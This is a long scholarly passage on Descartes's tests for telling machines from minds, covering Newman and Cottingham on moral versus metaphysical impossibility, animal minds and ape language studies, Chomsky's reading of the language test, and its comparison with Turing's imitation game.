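Descartes's 1646 letter to the Marquess of Newcastle is also a problem for Newman. In it, Descartes says that words, or other signs that are relevant to the topic and express no passion, can assure an observer that a body contains a thinking soul, which seems to offer a test that can certify a mind. Newman replies that the passage is the only one of its kind and leaves too much unclear. For example, Descartes does not say whether it is impossible or merely impractical for a machine to produce such signs, or explain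 how a remark can suit its context without the context counting as a stimulus.

Those are fair questions, but the letter makes good sense if the assurance is moral. Apt speech would then be excellent evidence of a mind, even though God could make a mindless thing that spoke aptly. Newman is right that passing the test could not prove with metaphysical certainty that something has a mind, but passing could still be evidence that it does.

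### "Not conceivable" and "morally impossible"

Descartes uses the phrase "morally impossible" only about the action test. He says of the language test that it is "not conceivable" (in the Cambridge translation) that a machine should arrange words to answer whatever people say to it.

The second phrase can sound much stronger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a 1643 letter to the theologian Voetius, in which Descartes says that it is impossible for the true God to be a deceiver because this implies a contradiction, "that is, it cannot be conceived". If he used the word in the same sense in 1637, he was saying that a conversing machine is metaphysically impossible. That fits Newman's strict claim if conversing means using words in order to answer, not merely producing the right ones. A body with that purpose would contradict the nature of matter as Descartes understood it.

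However, Descartes is describing a way to recognise machines. An observer cannot see whether a speaker has a purpose, so a machine's lack of purpose has to show in what it says. Newman answers that it often will. This is plausible for the porter, but by Newman's own account it need not be true of every machine, and Descartes says without qualification that machines could never use words as we do.

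The French wording is also weaker than the Cambridge translation suggests. In Veitch's closer translation, Descartes says that we may easily conceive a machine that utters words, "but not that" it arranges them to suit whatever people say. He may be saying only that he cannot imagine how such a machine would work. Cottingham reads him this way, and takes the sentence about organs to give the reason. But we often fail to conceive of things that turn out to be possible. Someone who had seen only sundials might have been unable to conceive of a clock that kept time at night.

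"Morally impossible" fits Cottingham's reading better. If a machine lacked only meaning, the number of its organs would be irrelevant, because no number of them would make it think. So when Descartes says that a machine could not have enough organs, he must be talking about how it behaves. Newman agrees, which is why he needs a separate practical claim. Newman's reading is better only if "not conceivable" is taken in its strongest sense, which the French does not require.

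### The metaphysical argument for dualism

Newman is nevertheless right that Descartes thought matter incapable of thinking. Descartes argues for this separately, in Part Four of the *Discourse*, without mentioning machines or conversation. He observes that he can suppose that he has no body and that no world exists, but cannot suppose that he does not exist. He concludes that he is a substance whose whole nature is to think, and that he needs no material thing to exist.

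Cottingham calls this one of the most notorious non sequiturs in the history of philosophy. A person can be certain that a glass contains water and doubt that it contains hydrogen, but it does not follow that the water could exist without hydrogen. A critic soon raised a similar objection, asking how Descartes could know that his nature consisted only in thinking just because he perceived nothing else in it.

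Descartes tried to repair the argument in the *Meditations* (1641). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs it on its most natural reading.

1. I clearly and distinctly understand mind without body, and body without mind.
2. God can bring about anything that I understand in this way.
3. So God can bring it about that mind and body exist apart.
4. If God can do this, they can exist apart.
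5. So mind and body can exist apart.

Arnauld objected that our understanding is limited, so a necessary connection between mind and body might exist without our perceiving it. Similarly, someone who knows no chemistry can fail to notice that water contains hydrogen. Even if my mind could exist without my body, some other body, such as a machine, might still be able to think. To rule that out, Descartes needs his further view that a thinking substance has no extension.

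If he is right about that, a thinking machine is metaphysically impossible, and no discovery about the brain could show otherwise. Later in Part Five he says that the rational soul could not possibly be derived from the power of matter and that God must create it specially. This is a much stronger claim than moral impossibility, so the two tests cannot support it without his metaphysics.

The two readings differ largely over whether to bring this metaphysics into Part Five. Newman does so deliberately, while admitting that it is an enormously generous assumption for a modern reader. Cottingham keeps the arguments apart and finds a conflict between them. When a critic pressed Descartes on whether bodies could think, he answered that he found no trace of thought in the nature of body. Cottingham points out that Descartes would not have accepted the same answer from a scholastic who found no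 trace of fire or life in matter. He would have told the scholastic to look at what tiny particles can do in complicated arrangements.

### What a talking machine would refute

Suppose someone builds a machine that answers whatever people say to it at least as well as the dullest human being, with no hidden person supplying the words. On Cottingham's reading, this would refute Descartes's scientific argument for a soul, or at least the part based on language. Descartes would have been wrong to expect that no arrangement of matter could do this. He would still have his metaphysical argument, but he could no longer cite observation as further evidence for an immaterial mind.

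On Newman's reading, the same machine would refute much less. Its success would show that the language test had failed to expose it, which Newman thinks Descartes allowed for. It might disprove the practical claim about machines built like human beings, but only if it had a human body. Large language models, which are neural networks trained on text to predict what comes next, would not count because they run on computers that fill whole buildings. No conversation could refute the claim that a machine cannot mean anything, because that claim implies nothing about what a machine will say. Anyone who doubted it would have to attack Descartes's argument that thinking things are not extended.

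## Animals as machines and speech as the mark of a mind

Descartes had no machine in human shape to test, but he could apply his two tests to animals. None that he knew of could talk, and he thought that even the cleverest failed outside a narrow range of tasks. He concluded that animals are machines without minds, a view known as the beast-machine doctrine. In a letter of 1638, which Jonathan Bennett translates in *Selected Correspondence of Descartes* (2013), he remarked that children and fools would ridicule anyone who publicly denied that animals have souls like ours.

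### Montaigne's principle and Descartes's answer

Montaigne defended animals in *Apology for Raymond Sebond* in the 1580s. He called presumption our "natural and original disease" and thought that people rank themselves above other creatures out of vanity. He observed that swallows pick the best nesting place out of a thousand and that bees keep better order than most human societies. In a passage in *Essays of Montaigne, vol. 5*, he describes a nest that fits its builder so exactly that nothing else can get in, not even seawater, and asks why we look down on work we can neither copy nor understand.

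His argument rests on the principle that "we must infer from like results like faculties" (quoted in *Unmasking Descartes's Case for the Bete Machine Doctrine*). We build and plan by using reason, so animals that build and plan must use it too. A later edition of the essay adds that richer results show richer faculties, in which case the swallow may reason better than we do.

Descartes thought that Montaigne had misjudged how much people do without thought. In his 1646 letter to the Marquess of Newcastle, he points out that we often walk and eat without attending to what we are doing, and that when we fall we put out our hands even if we have resolved not to. He had heard that sleepwalkers sometimes swim across rivers where they would drown if they were awake. If a human body can do all this by mechanism, similar behavior in an animal is no evidence of thought.

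Descartes explained animal learning the same way. In 1630 he guessed that a dog whipped five or six times to the sound of a violin would howl and run away when it next heard the music. He replied to stories about animals burying their dead that cats and dogs also scratch the earth to bury their excrement, yet hardly ever succeed in covering it, so they must act from instinct. This is a fair reply about burial, but he had much less to say about the cunning of dogs and foxes. He told Henry More only that he could easily explain it by the structure of their bodies.

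### The man who grew up among automata

In the 1638 letter, Descartes answers objections from Alphonse Pollot, a soldier and courtier. He imagines a man who has never seen any animal except human beings. The man studies mechanics and helps build automata shaped like men, horses, dogs and birds. They walk, eat and breathe, cry when struck, and run from loud noises. He sometimes mistakes an artificial man for a real one, and learns from experience to rely on the language test and the action test. He has also studied plants, and knows that natural things are far more finely made than anything a craftsman builds.

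One day he sees real animals, which fail in the same two ways as his machines. Descartes says the man will take them for automata made by nature, much better than his own, and will not suppose that they have any real feeling or emotion. Descartes asks whether we should trust this man's verdict or the one we reached as children and have kept out of habit.

The story replaces one prejudice with another. The man has spent his life among people who talk and machines that do not, so he has never met anything that feels but cannot talk. If such things exist, his upbringing would lead him to mistake all of them for machines.

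### The magpie, the deaf and the oyster

In the letter to Newcastle, Descartes accepts as evidence of a thinking soul only signs that are about some topic and do not express a passion, by which he means something like fear, hope or hunger. The speech of madmen passes this test because, unlike a parrot's, it is about something, even when it makes no sense.

The condition about passion rules out cries of joy or pain, and also trained tricks. Someone can teach a magpie to greet its mistress by giving it a titbit each time it does. The greeting then expresses the bird's hope of food, and Descartes thinks this sort of hope can move a body without any thought. He says the same of everything people teach dogs, horses and monkeys to do.

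Descartes then rejects two explanations for animals' apparent lack of language. The first is that they lack the organs for speech. He replies that magpies can pronounce words, while deaf people who lack the use of speech invent signs of their own. The second is that animals have a language we do not understand. Descartes thinks that since dogs make their passions clear to us, they would make their thoughts clear too if they had any.

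The condition is harder to apply than he suggests. "Pass the salt" expresses a wish, and so does much ordinary conversation. An observer who excludes every sign that could serve an animal's appetites may find very little left that the animal could be right or wrong about.

Newcastle might still have replied that animals, since their organs are much like ours, could have thoughts of a less perfect kind. Descartes answers that they would then have immortal souls as we do, and that we could not grant such souls to some animals without granting them to all, including oysters and sponges. Few people would now accept either step. A dog has a brain and an oyster has only a few clusters of nerve cells, so one can reasonably treat them differently.

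### What Descartes conceded to More

By February 1649 Descartes was more cautious. He told More that nobody can prove either that animals think or that they don't, because "the human mind doesn't reach into their hearts". When he considered which view was more probable, he found only one argument for animal thought, that animals have sense organs like ours and so probably have sensations like ours. He gave several arguments against it. He thought it more likely that caterpillars move like machines than that they have immortal souls. He also argued that convulsions show a body can move vigorously in spite of the mind, and that since people can build automata, nature presumably can too. But his main reason was that no animal had ever used real speech, which he called the only certain sign of thought hidden in a body.

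More objected that infants do not speak either. Descartes replied in April that he credits infants with minds because they have the same nature as adults, whereas no animal ever develops far enough to give any certain sign of thought. So he judges each creature by its kind. Newman suggests that, on this view, reasoned behaviour in one member of a species would be enough to show that the others are not machines either. If so, the discovery of a single talking ape would refute the doctrine for apes.

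### Newman's four steps

Newman reconstructs the whole case as an argument from probability:

1. Physiology shows that mechanical causes are enough to explain everything animals do, except what looks like reasoning.
2. Comparing animals with people shows that mechanism is also the best explanation of what looks like reasoning.
3. We should do without entities that explain nothing.
4. So we should do without animal souls, and with them all animal consciousness.

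The first step was harder to accept for readers trained in the universities, who already agreed that animals lack reason but thought that animals needed a soul to sense things. Arnauld found it incredible that light from a wolf's body could strike a sheep's eyes, stir the fibres of its optic nerves and make it run away without a soul. Another group of critics offered to bet Descartes whatever he liked that mechanics could never explain animal behaviour.

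Descartes does not state the third step in the *Discourse*, and without it the conclusion does not follow. Even if mechanism explains everything an animal does, the animal might also have feelings that don't affect its behaviour. Newman finds the missing step in the *Treatise on Man*, where Descartes says that nature always acts by the simplest means. Newman also has a good explanation for the later silence, which is that Descartes wanted to avoid a dispute. In 1642 Descartes scolded his follower Regius, a professor at Utrecht, for openly rejecting the scholastics' substantial forms, which included animal souls. He told Regius that he should have said only that he had no need of them, and that his audience would then have dropped them without a quarrel.

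An appeal to simplicity is consistent with what Descartes conceded to More, since it offers a reason to believe one view without proving the alternative false. But simplicity can also favour Montaigne. When a person burns a hand, a signal runs along the nerves, the person cries out, and it hurts. A dog has similar nerves and cries out in a similar way. It is arguably simpler to suppose that the burn hurts in both cases than that such nerves and cries are accompanied by pain in only one species. Descartes reaches the opposite result because he counts substances, and in his philosophy each creature that feels requires an additional immortal soul.

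### The wasp that repeats itself

For the second step, Newman applies the clock argument to animals. If animals reasoned, they would adapt when circumstances changed, as a reasoning clock would stay silent in a house where someone was ill. His example is a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*, which paralyses a cricket and drags it to her burrow as food for her young. She leaves it on the threshold while she goes in to inspect, then comes out and pulls it inside. If someone moves the cricket a few inches during the inspection, the wasp brings it back to the threshold and inspects the burrow again. In the version Newman quotes, from a 1963 book by the engineer Dean Wooldridge, this happened forty times in a row.

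*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published it in 1879, and finds that Fabre's results were mixed. The wasps in one colony never changed their routine. In a second colony, after two or three trials, a wasp seized the cricket by its antennae and dragged it straight in, and her neighbours eventually did the same. A third group kept repeating the routine, like the first. George and Elizabeth Peckham later tried the experiment on an American *Sphex*, which also gave up the inspection after a number of trials. A popular biology book of 1931, probably Wooldridge's source, reported the Peckhams' result in the same paragraph as Fabre's. Wooldridge left out the Peckhams' result, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter then made his version famous.

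Descartes allowed his machines memory, and a machine with memory could drop a step after a few repetitions, so the wasps that adapted do not prove Montaigne right. Still, the episode shows how easily an observer can make animals seem rigid by reporting only the rigid cases. Nor does one such failure show that an animal has no reason at all, since people who have moved house sometimes drive home to the old address. Newman accepts this, and thinks that such a failure shows only that the particular behaviour was mechanical. Descartes therefore needed evidence of failure across the whole range of animal behaviour, and he never collected it. In 1645 he wrote that he could not finish his treatise on animals, begun more than fifteen years earlier, because he had yet to make many of the observations it required.

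### Did he deny that animals feel?

Descartes tells More that animals communicate their anger, fear and hunger, and that he does not deny them sensation "in so far as that depends on a part of the body". Cottingham argues from such remarks that Descartes denied animals reason but never committed himself to the "monstrous thesis" that they feel nothing.

Newman replies that Descartes uses words like "hunger" and "pain" both for a conscious state and for the bodily process that accompanies it in us. The man-machine of the *Treatise* has hunger, joy and sadness, although by hypothesis it has no soul. In a letter to Mersenne, Descartes says that animals undergo only the movements that go with pain, "not pain in the strict sense". Elsewhere he says that animals see as we do when our mind is on something else and our limbs respond to things we do not notice seeing.

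Newman has the stronger case. The letter of 1638 also supports him. In it, Descartes imagines a man who grew up among automata and concludes that animals have no real feeling, and Descartes clearly means us to agree. He also counts seeing and hearing as kinds of thought in this letter, so when he denies that animals think, he is denying them conscious sight as well as reason.

Descartes's best evidence, that animals do not speak, does not show that they feel no pain. A dog's lack of speech might show that it has no opinions to share, but a howl is what one would expect from an animal that feels pain and cannot talk about it. Descartes gets from "no reason" to "no feeling" only through his view that reason and feeling both belong to one indivisible thinking substance. Someone who rejects that view can accept everything he says about speech and still think that whipping a dog is cruel.

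### Gassendi's objection and La Mettrie's ape

Pierre Gassendi, a French priest and philosopher who revived ancient atomism, saw in 1641 that the argument might also apply to people. According to Newman, he complained that Descartes explains animal behaviour by blind impulse but explains similar behaviour in people quite differently. Gassendi also thought that animals have their own speech and that it is unfair to expect them to use ours.

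The appeal to simplicity makes his first complaint more serious. If mechanism fully explains why a person flinches from a flame, then the pain explains nothing, and by the third step of the argument we should not posit it. Descartes can answer that he knows his own pain directly, but for everyone else he has to rely on speech and the assumption that whatever talks as he does also feels as he does. Newman believes that Descartes's account of human agency offers a better reply, but does not develop that reply.

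The physician Julien Offray de La Mettrie accepted that humans are machines too. In *Man a Machine*, published in Leiden at the end of 1747, he praised Descartes for showing that animals are machines, and dismissed Descartes's separate human soul as a ruse to get his work past the theologians. La Mettrie cited medical evidence that fever, opium and wine alter the mind by altering the body, and that muscles keep contracting after they are cut out. He concluded that a human being is an animal with a better-organised brain and a better education.

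La Mettrie also proposed trying to teach an ape to speak, using the method of Johann Conrad Amman, a Swiss physician working in Holland. Amman had taught deaf pupils to speak by training them to copy the movements of the mouth and throat. La Mettrie suggested choosing an ape with an intelligent face, neither too young nor too old. He thought the ape might well learn, and that it would then be a man in the full sense. If it did learn, Descartes's reasoning would imply that its species had a rational soul, whereas La Mettrie would have taken the result as more evidence that nobody needs one.

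### Teaching apes to talk

In the late 1940s the psychologists Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee called Viki in their home and tried to teach her to speak, much as La Mettrie had suggested. After years of training she could say about four words, including "mama" and "cup". Apes have poor control of their voices, so later researchers turned to gestures and symbols, which Descartes's test also allows. Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching American Sign Language to the chimpanzee Washoe in 1966, and she learned roughly 130 signs.

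The best-known negative result comes from Herbert Terrace and colleagues, who taught signs to a chimpanzee called Nim and published *Can an Ape Create a Sentence?* in 1979. They analysed more than 19,000 of his combinations and at first found what looked like rules of word order. But videotapes showed that most of Nim's utterances followed a prompt from his teacher, that he often copied the teacher's signs, and that he interrupted far more than a child does. His longest utterance, a request for an orange, ran to sixteen signs but used only five different ones. This resembles the behaviour of Descartes's magpie, which was taught to say a word to get food.

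Kanzi, a bonobo who picked up a keyboard of symbols while researchers were trying to teach his adoptive mother, did better at understanding. In *Language Comprehension in Ape and Child*, Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues (1993) report giving him 660 spoken requests, many of them too odd for him to guess the answer from habit. In the blind trials the speaker stayed out of his sight so he could not follow her eyes. He carried out about 72 per cent of the requests correctly, against about 66 per cent for a two-year-old girl. This result is hard to explain by a separate response for each sentence. Kanzi could respond to the meaning of much of what people said to him, but he rarely used the keyboard to tell them anything, and some 96 per cent of his utterances on it were requests.

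### Combinations of calls in the wild

Gassendi's second complaint suggests studying the animals' own signals instead. Two 2025 studies found that wild apes combine calls more flexibly than most researchers had thought. In one, Cédric Girard-Buttoz and colleagues recorded 4,323 utterances from 53 chimpanzees in the Taï forest of Ivory Coast. They compared what was happening when the chimpanzees gave each of 16 two-call combinations with what was happening when they gave the single calls. Some combinations added the meanings of the two calls together, some narrowed a meaning, and others had a meaning that could not be predicted from either call.

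In *Extensive Compositionality in Bonobos*, Mélissa Berthet, Martin Surbeck and Simon Townsend analyzed 700 recordings of bonobo calls. For each recording, they noted more than 300 features of the situation, such as what the caller was doing and what happened next. They then mapped every call and combination by meaning, placing calls from similar situations close together. Four combinations had meanings related to those of their parts. In three of the four, one call seemed to modify the other, much as "good" in "good cook" means good at cooking, whereas a "tall cook" is just someone who is both tall and a cook.

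These findings count against Descartes's picture of animal calls as a fixed set of cries, one for each passion. But two-call combinations can convey only a limited range of messages, far less varied than the language test requires. Both teams inferred what a call means from the circumstances in which apes give it, so a remark about something absent, or about nothing in particular, would look to them like noise. Studies of this design can show that apes combine meanings, but they are poorly suited to finding the kind of sign Descartes asked for, one not tied to present needs.

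### Thought without speech

Even if humans are still the only animals that talk in Descartes's sense, he can conclude that other animals have no thoughts only if anything with thoughts would express them. Expressing thoughts requires a wish to tell others things and the equipment for language. Descartes considered only the equipment in the mouth and throat. He took reason to be a universal instrument, so he did not expect a thinking creature to need special machinery in the brain to put its thoughts into signs.

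Speech requires more than the ability to reason, as cases of aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, show. In *Agrammatic but Numerate*, Rosemary Varley and colleagues (2005) tested three men with large injuries to the left side of the brain. The men had severe trouble with grammar and could not reliably use word order to tell who had done what to whom. Yet all three could calculate, even when the order of the numbers or the position of the brackets changed the answer. The study shows that demanding reasoning can continue when grammar fails. It does not show that a creature could acquire such skills without ever having had language, because the men had learned arithmetic before they lost their grammar.

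Researchers have to look for thought in what animals do. In another 2025 study, Luke Townrow and Christopher Krupenye hid a treat under one of three cups while a bonobo watched. A human partner, who would hand over the treat if he found it, also watched unless his view was blocked. The three bonobos, one of them Kanzi, pointed to the right cup sooner and more often when the partner had not seen where the treat was hidden. They apparently kept track of what he knew and used a sign to give him the information he lacked.

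Descartes could still say that the bonobos pointed because they wanted the food, and so expressed only a passion. That would be true of their motive, but it would not explain why they pointed more when their partner had not seen the treat, since they wanted it just as much when he had. A mechanism might track what a partner has seen, and three animals are a small sample. Even so, the result is evidence of thinking in animals that cannot hold a conversation. The language test excludes this evidence because it makes their lack of speech decisive.

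## Chomsky's reading of the language test

Descartes's remarks on speech returned to scientific discussion in 1966, when the American linguist Noam Chomsky published *Cartesian Linguistics*. In the chapter *Creative aspect of language use*, Chomsky (2009) admits that Descartes makes "only scant reference to language", but thinks these few remarks are important.

Descartes had asked how an observer could tell whether something that looks human has a mind. Chomsky assumed that people have minds, and asked what a science of language would have to explain about the way they talk. As Carchidi puts it, observations that once served as a test for other minds now describe an intellectual freedom peculiar to human beings. Chomsky calls this the creative aspect of language use. Creative use in this sense requires no literary merit, and includes telling a plumber that the tap drips only when the washing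 machine is on.

Some of what Chomsky says about speech would be very hard to check from outside. Such claims can be part of a description of people, but a test for minds can use only what an observer can check in a stranger.

### Three features of ordinary speech

Speech is creative in Chomsky's sense only if it has three features at once.

Speech must be free from stimulus control, which means that nothing in the speaker's surroundings or bodily condition determines what she says, though her surroundings may prompt her to speak. A speaking calculator lacks this freedom because the keys pressed determine every word. It does have the other two features, since its answers always fit and there is no limit to the sums one could give it, at least if its memory can grow. A parrot that says "good morning" whenever the door opens is a less exact example, because it also has only one thing to say.

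Speech must also be unbounded. By combining a finite stock of words, speakers can produce and understand indefinitely many sentences, including ones they have never encountered. This is a claim about ability, and Carchidi grants that people rely heavily on stock phrases. A hospital patient who cannot speak might communicate by pointing to one of forty phrases on a board. Her messages are free and appropriate but not unbounded. If the closest phrase is "Please open the window", she cannot explain that the window is fine and the radiator is too hot.

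Finally, speech must be appropriate, which means that it suits the situation and coheres with what others have said, and that the other people present can recognise this. A computer that uses random numbers to build grammatical sentences will never run out of sentences, and nothing in the room affects which one it produces. But if someone asks it the time, its reply may have nothing to do with the question.

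### The dispute with Skinner

Chomsky had argued for the first feature some years before he wrote about Descartes, in a dispute with B. F. Skinner, a leading behaviourist psychologist. In *Verbal Behavior* (1957), Skinner tried to explain speech with concepts from experiments on animals. A rat in a box learns to press a bar because pressing releases a food pellet. If the pellet comes only when a light flashes, the rat learns to press only then, and the light controls the pressing. Skinner thought speech worked in much the same way, so that a psychologist who knew the speaker's present surroundings, and which of her past responses had brought rewards, could predict and control what she said.

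Skinner gives the example of a person who looks at a painting and says "Dutch". He claims that subtle properties of the painting control this response. Chomsky (1959), in *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, points out that the viewer could also have said that the painting clashed with the wallpaper or hung too low, or asked whether anyone remembered last summer's camping trip. Skinner would have to find a different property of the painting to act as the stimulus for each remark. The experimenter can see the light before the rat presses the bar, but the psychologist can identify the painting's property only after hearing the remark, so the theory can't predict what the viewer will say.

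Names cause a similar problem. Skinner holds that a proper noun is a response under the control of a particular person or thing. Chomsky replies that he has often used the words "Eisenhower" and "Moscow", though he has never been stimulated by the man or the city. Skinner also says that an envoy who returns home and reports on events abroad is under "remote stimulus control". Chomsky objects that "control" here has lost any connection with the experiments that gave it meaning.

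Skinner could answer that the viewer's past matters as well as the painting. Someone whose teachers praised her for recognising painters may say "Dutch", while a decorator may mention the wallpaper. This is plausible, but nobody has a record of every reward in a speaker's life, so the psychologist would have to guess the history from the remark, and the prediction would again come too late. *Verbal Behavior* was also about how people acquire language, and the outcome on that question is less clear. *How Much of Language Acquisition Does Operant Conditioning Explain?* notes that textbooks often present the debate as if Chomsky won. Rewards may well help children learn to talk, even if they don't let us predict what an adult will say about a painting.

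Chomsky's argument is compatible with speech having a cause. In the same review, he says that one would expect predicting the behavior of a complex organism "(or machine)" to require knowledge of its internal structure as well as the stimuli acting on it. The viewer's remark could therefore have a cause inside her head. A machine with a rich enough memory could also be free from stimulus control in the sense that Chomsky's argument against Skinner requires.

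### Finite rules and free use

Descartes could not see how a machine could hold enough replies. Chomsky argues in *The Galilean Challenge* that nobody before the twentieth century had the intellectual tools to explain how a finite thing could produce unlimited variety. Alonzo Church, Kurt Gödel, Emil Post and Alan Turing provided those tools by developing the theory of computability, which studies what step-by-step procedures can do.

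Two rules are enough to show the principle:

1. "It rained" is a sentence.
2. Putting "Anna said that" or "Tom said that" in front of any sentence makes another sentence.

Because the second rule applies to its own results, there is no longest sentence. Applying it ten times can give 1,024 different sentences, and applying it twenty times can give more than a million, all from six words. The grammar of a real language is far more complicated, but it can be finite for the same reason.

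With rules like these, a machine would not need a stored reply for every remark, but it would still have to choose a suitable sentence.

The two rules allow "Tom said that it rained" but do not determine when a speaker chooses to say it. Chomsky therefore separates linguistic competence, a speaker's internal system of knowledge, from performance, her use of it. He draws a comparison with arithmetic. Someone who knows how to multiply may still lose track of the digits when she does it in her head, because the task also draws on memory. Her mistakes do not show that her knowledge of arithmetic is faulty, and we can study that knowledge separately.

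Psychologists can also study the limits of memory, but Chomsky thinks the free choice of what to say remains a mystery. He quotes the neuroscientists Emilio Bizzi and Robert Ajemian, who wrote that even for movements as simple as raising an arm, we have some idea of how the puppet and its strings work but "lack insight into the mind of the puppeteer".

Carchidi defends the split as a deliberate lowering of expectations that made part of the problem manageable. He also suggests that the rest may never be manageable, because scientific explanations deal with what is determined or random, and ordinary speech appears to be neither, yet it is appropriate. But something can be both appropriate and determined. When a driver misses a turning, a satnav's new directions suit the situation, and its program determines them all. Carchidi's suggestion therefore depends on the claim that speech is not determined,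 which is the hardest of Chomsky's claims to establish.

Carchidi adds that linguists in Chomsky's tradition usually attribute the mystery to the limits of human understanding. If they are right, our failure to explain the free use of language is no evidence for an immaterial soul, because we would also fail if the explanation were physical but beyond our understanding.

### Is "uncaused" speech in Descartes?

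Appropriateness is clearly in the *Discourse*, where the machine has to respond to the meaning of what people say. Unboundedness appears in a looser form, since Descartes's argument requires only a very large number of possible remarks, not infinitely many.

Chomsky's point about freedom from stimuli has some support in Descartes's texts. The machine that cries out when touched produces words in response to an external stimulus. The magpie that greets its mistress for a titbit does so because of a passion, which is close to what Chomsky calls an internal physiological state. Cottingham calls Descartes's argument "Chomskian", though he admits the anachronism, because he takes it to start from the observation that a machine is essentially a stimulus-response device.

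But Chomsky often says something stronger. Asoulin (2013), in *The Creative Aspect of Language Use and the Implications for Linguistic Science*, quotes a 1996 passage in which Chomsky describes ordinary speech as "appropriate to circumstances but uncaused". The language test does not require speech to be uncaused. Descartes's machine fails because its range of responses is too narrow, and he does not suggest that a better speaker's words would have no causes.

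In *The Galilean Challenge*, Chomsky supports his reading with a passage about the will, in which Descartes says that when we affirm or deny what the intellect puts forward, "we do not feel we are determined by any external force". The passage comes from the Fourth Meditation, where Descartes is explaining how people fall into error, but Chomsky presents it as part of an argument about language in the Second. The passage does not mention language. It also describes how choosing feels, which does not help someone observing a stranger. Descartes believed that the will is free, so he would probably have agreed that people speak freely, but he did not make that freedom a condition of passing the language test.

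### Could an observer check the features?

Asoulin gives the example of a person who talks about elephants when nothing nearby could have prompted it, or about Federico García Lorca's *Poet in New York* when the only things nearby are elephants and the African landscape. He says that nothing in the speaker's environment could have caused such remarks, but an observer can't be sure of this. A grey raincoat might have reminded the first speaker of an elephant, and an observer who ruled out the raincoat could still have missed some other cause.

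Repeating the situation also does not show whether a speaker's words have causes. If she says something different the second time, it may be because she remembers the first, and a machine that chose its remarks at random would vary them too. An observer can establish that no simple rule connects her surroundings with her words, which is enough to refute Skinner, but her words could still have causes.

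Asoulin himself says that the issue is whether a scientific theory of language can make any use of such causes, not whether they exist. Put this way, the claim is much easier to defend. But it concerns what scientists can usefully study, and they might fail just as thoroughly with the behaviour of a sufficiently complicated machine.

Appropriateness is easier to recognise but harder to define. Speech is supposed to be free from control by the situation, so "appropriate" cannot mean "caused by the situation". Chomsky says that others in a conversation recognise a remark as appropriate, that they might have reacted in similar ways, and that it evokes thoughts in them that correspond to the speaker's. Asoulin thinks that appealing to what speakers and hearers find coherent only restates the problem. He also notes that when a remark seems out of place, people look for an interpretation that makes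 it fit. For example, they could take the sentence about the bishop's sister as a joke, or as a rude refusal to tell the time.

This circularity matters less for a test than for a theory. A researcher could mix the real replies from some conversations with replies taken from others, and ask people who were not present to pick out the real ones. If they did much better than chance, they could evidently recognise appropriateness without a definition. The language test requires little more than this, because Descartes relies on an ordinary listener's judgement.

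Chomsky's definition is less suitable for a test because it refers to the speaker's thoughts. This is not a problem when everyone agrees that the speaker has thoughts, but anyone using the definition to find out whether a machine thinks would already need to know the answer.

### The historians' objections

In *Cartesian Linguistics*, Chomsky also claims that a tradition runs from Descartes through the Port-Royal *Grammar* of 1660, by Antoine Arnauld and Claude Lancelot, to the German Romantics. According to Greco's *As Fontes Cartesianas de Noam Chomsky* (2025), Chomsky wrote the book after a summer course in 1965 with Hans Aarsleff, a historian of linguistics. Aarsleff became one of the book's severest critics, and in 1971 he published an article titled "Cartesian Linguistics: History or Fantasy?"

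Historians objected that nothing justified calling the Port-Royal theory of language Cartesian. They also argued that the English empiricist John Locke, whom Chomsky places on the opposing side, was the dominant influence on later work. Their main example was a 1746 essay by the French philosopher Condillac, which used Locke's principles to revive linguistic theory, including universal grammar. The Spectator (1971) accused Chomsky of inventing distinguished predecessors for a theory he already had, through selective reading and misrepresentation.

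The Spectator's reviewer was right that the theory came first. McGilvray and Busa (2011) date Chomsky's extensive reading of Descartes and his successors to the end of the 1950s, after he had published *Syntactic Structures* (1957). Chomsky did not conceal this. In a 1967 preface to his review of Skinner, he wrote that he would now be "less ahistorical" about his own view, which he had come to regard as part of a largely forgotten rationalist tradition. He wrote *Cartesian Linguistics* openly from a modern standpoint, choosing topics that anticipated the linguistics of his day. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of pretension, but not to the evidence about Locke. He has not changed his position on Port-Royal, and in *The Galilean Challenge* he still calls Descartes one of the most important influences on the Port-Royal grammar.

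Greco regards the question of whether Chomsky is really a Cartesian as a false problem. He lists the passages from Descartes that Chomsky cites and compares Chomsky's interpretation with the originals. This is more useful for the language test than the historians' evidence about Port-Royal and Condillac, which concerns what later writers took from Descartes. Chomsky could be wrong about all of those writers and still be right about Descartes's example of a machine that cries out when touched.

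## Descartes's test and Turing's imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the English mathematician Alan Turing (1912–1954) took up Descartes's question of whether conversation can be used to distinguish a machine from a person. Unlike Descartes, he expected machines to pass such a test. He thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to discuss, and replaced it with a question about what he called the imitation game.

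### The game of 1950

The imitation game begins with a man, a woman and an interrogator, who sits in a separate room and knows the other two only as X and Y. The interrogator questions both and tries to work out which is the woman. The man tries to make the interrogator guess wrong. If asked about his hair, he may say that the longest strands are about nine inches long. The woman tries to help the interrogator, but insisting that she is the woman is no use, because the man can say the same. The players type their answers so that their voices don't identify them.

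Then a machine takes the man's place. Turing asks whether the interrogator will now decide wrongly as often as before. If the interrogator was wrong in 30 out of 100 games with a man, he would have to be wrong in about 30 out of 100 with the machine. One game proves little, so Turing suggests using several interrogators and compiling statistics.

A few pages later Turing gives the woman's part to a man, and readers disagree about whether the machine has to imitate a woman or just a human being. Abramson (2011), in *Descartes' influence on Turing*, agrees with most commentators that gender doesn't matter to the test. In this version the interrogator exchanges text with a person and a computer, and the computer succeeds if the interrogator does no better than chance at telling them apart.

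Turing also predicted that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. He did not propose this figure as a pass mark. An interrogator who guessed would be right half the time, so a machine that fulfilled the prediction could still fall well short of Abramson's standard.

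### Comparing the two tests

| | Language test (1637) | Imitation game (1950) |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Answer the meaning of whatever people say | Answer typed questions so that the interrogator takes the machine for the human player |
| Judge | Any observer, with no time limit | An average interrogator, with five minutes in Turing's forecast |
| Human competitor | None | One, who tries to help the interrogator |
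| Standard of success | What the dullest people can do | The interrogator errs as often as when a man plays |
| What success shows | On the usual reading, that the thing almost certainly has a mind | A "yes" to the question that replaces "Can machines think?" |
| What failure shows | That the thing is a machine, unless youth, illness or injury explains it | Very little |

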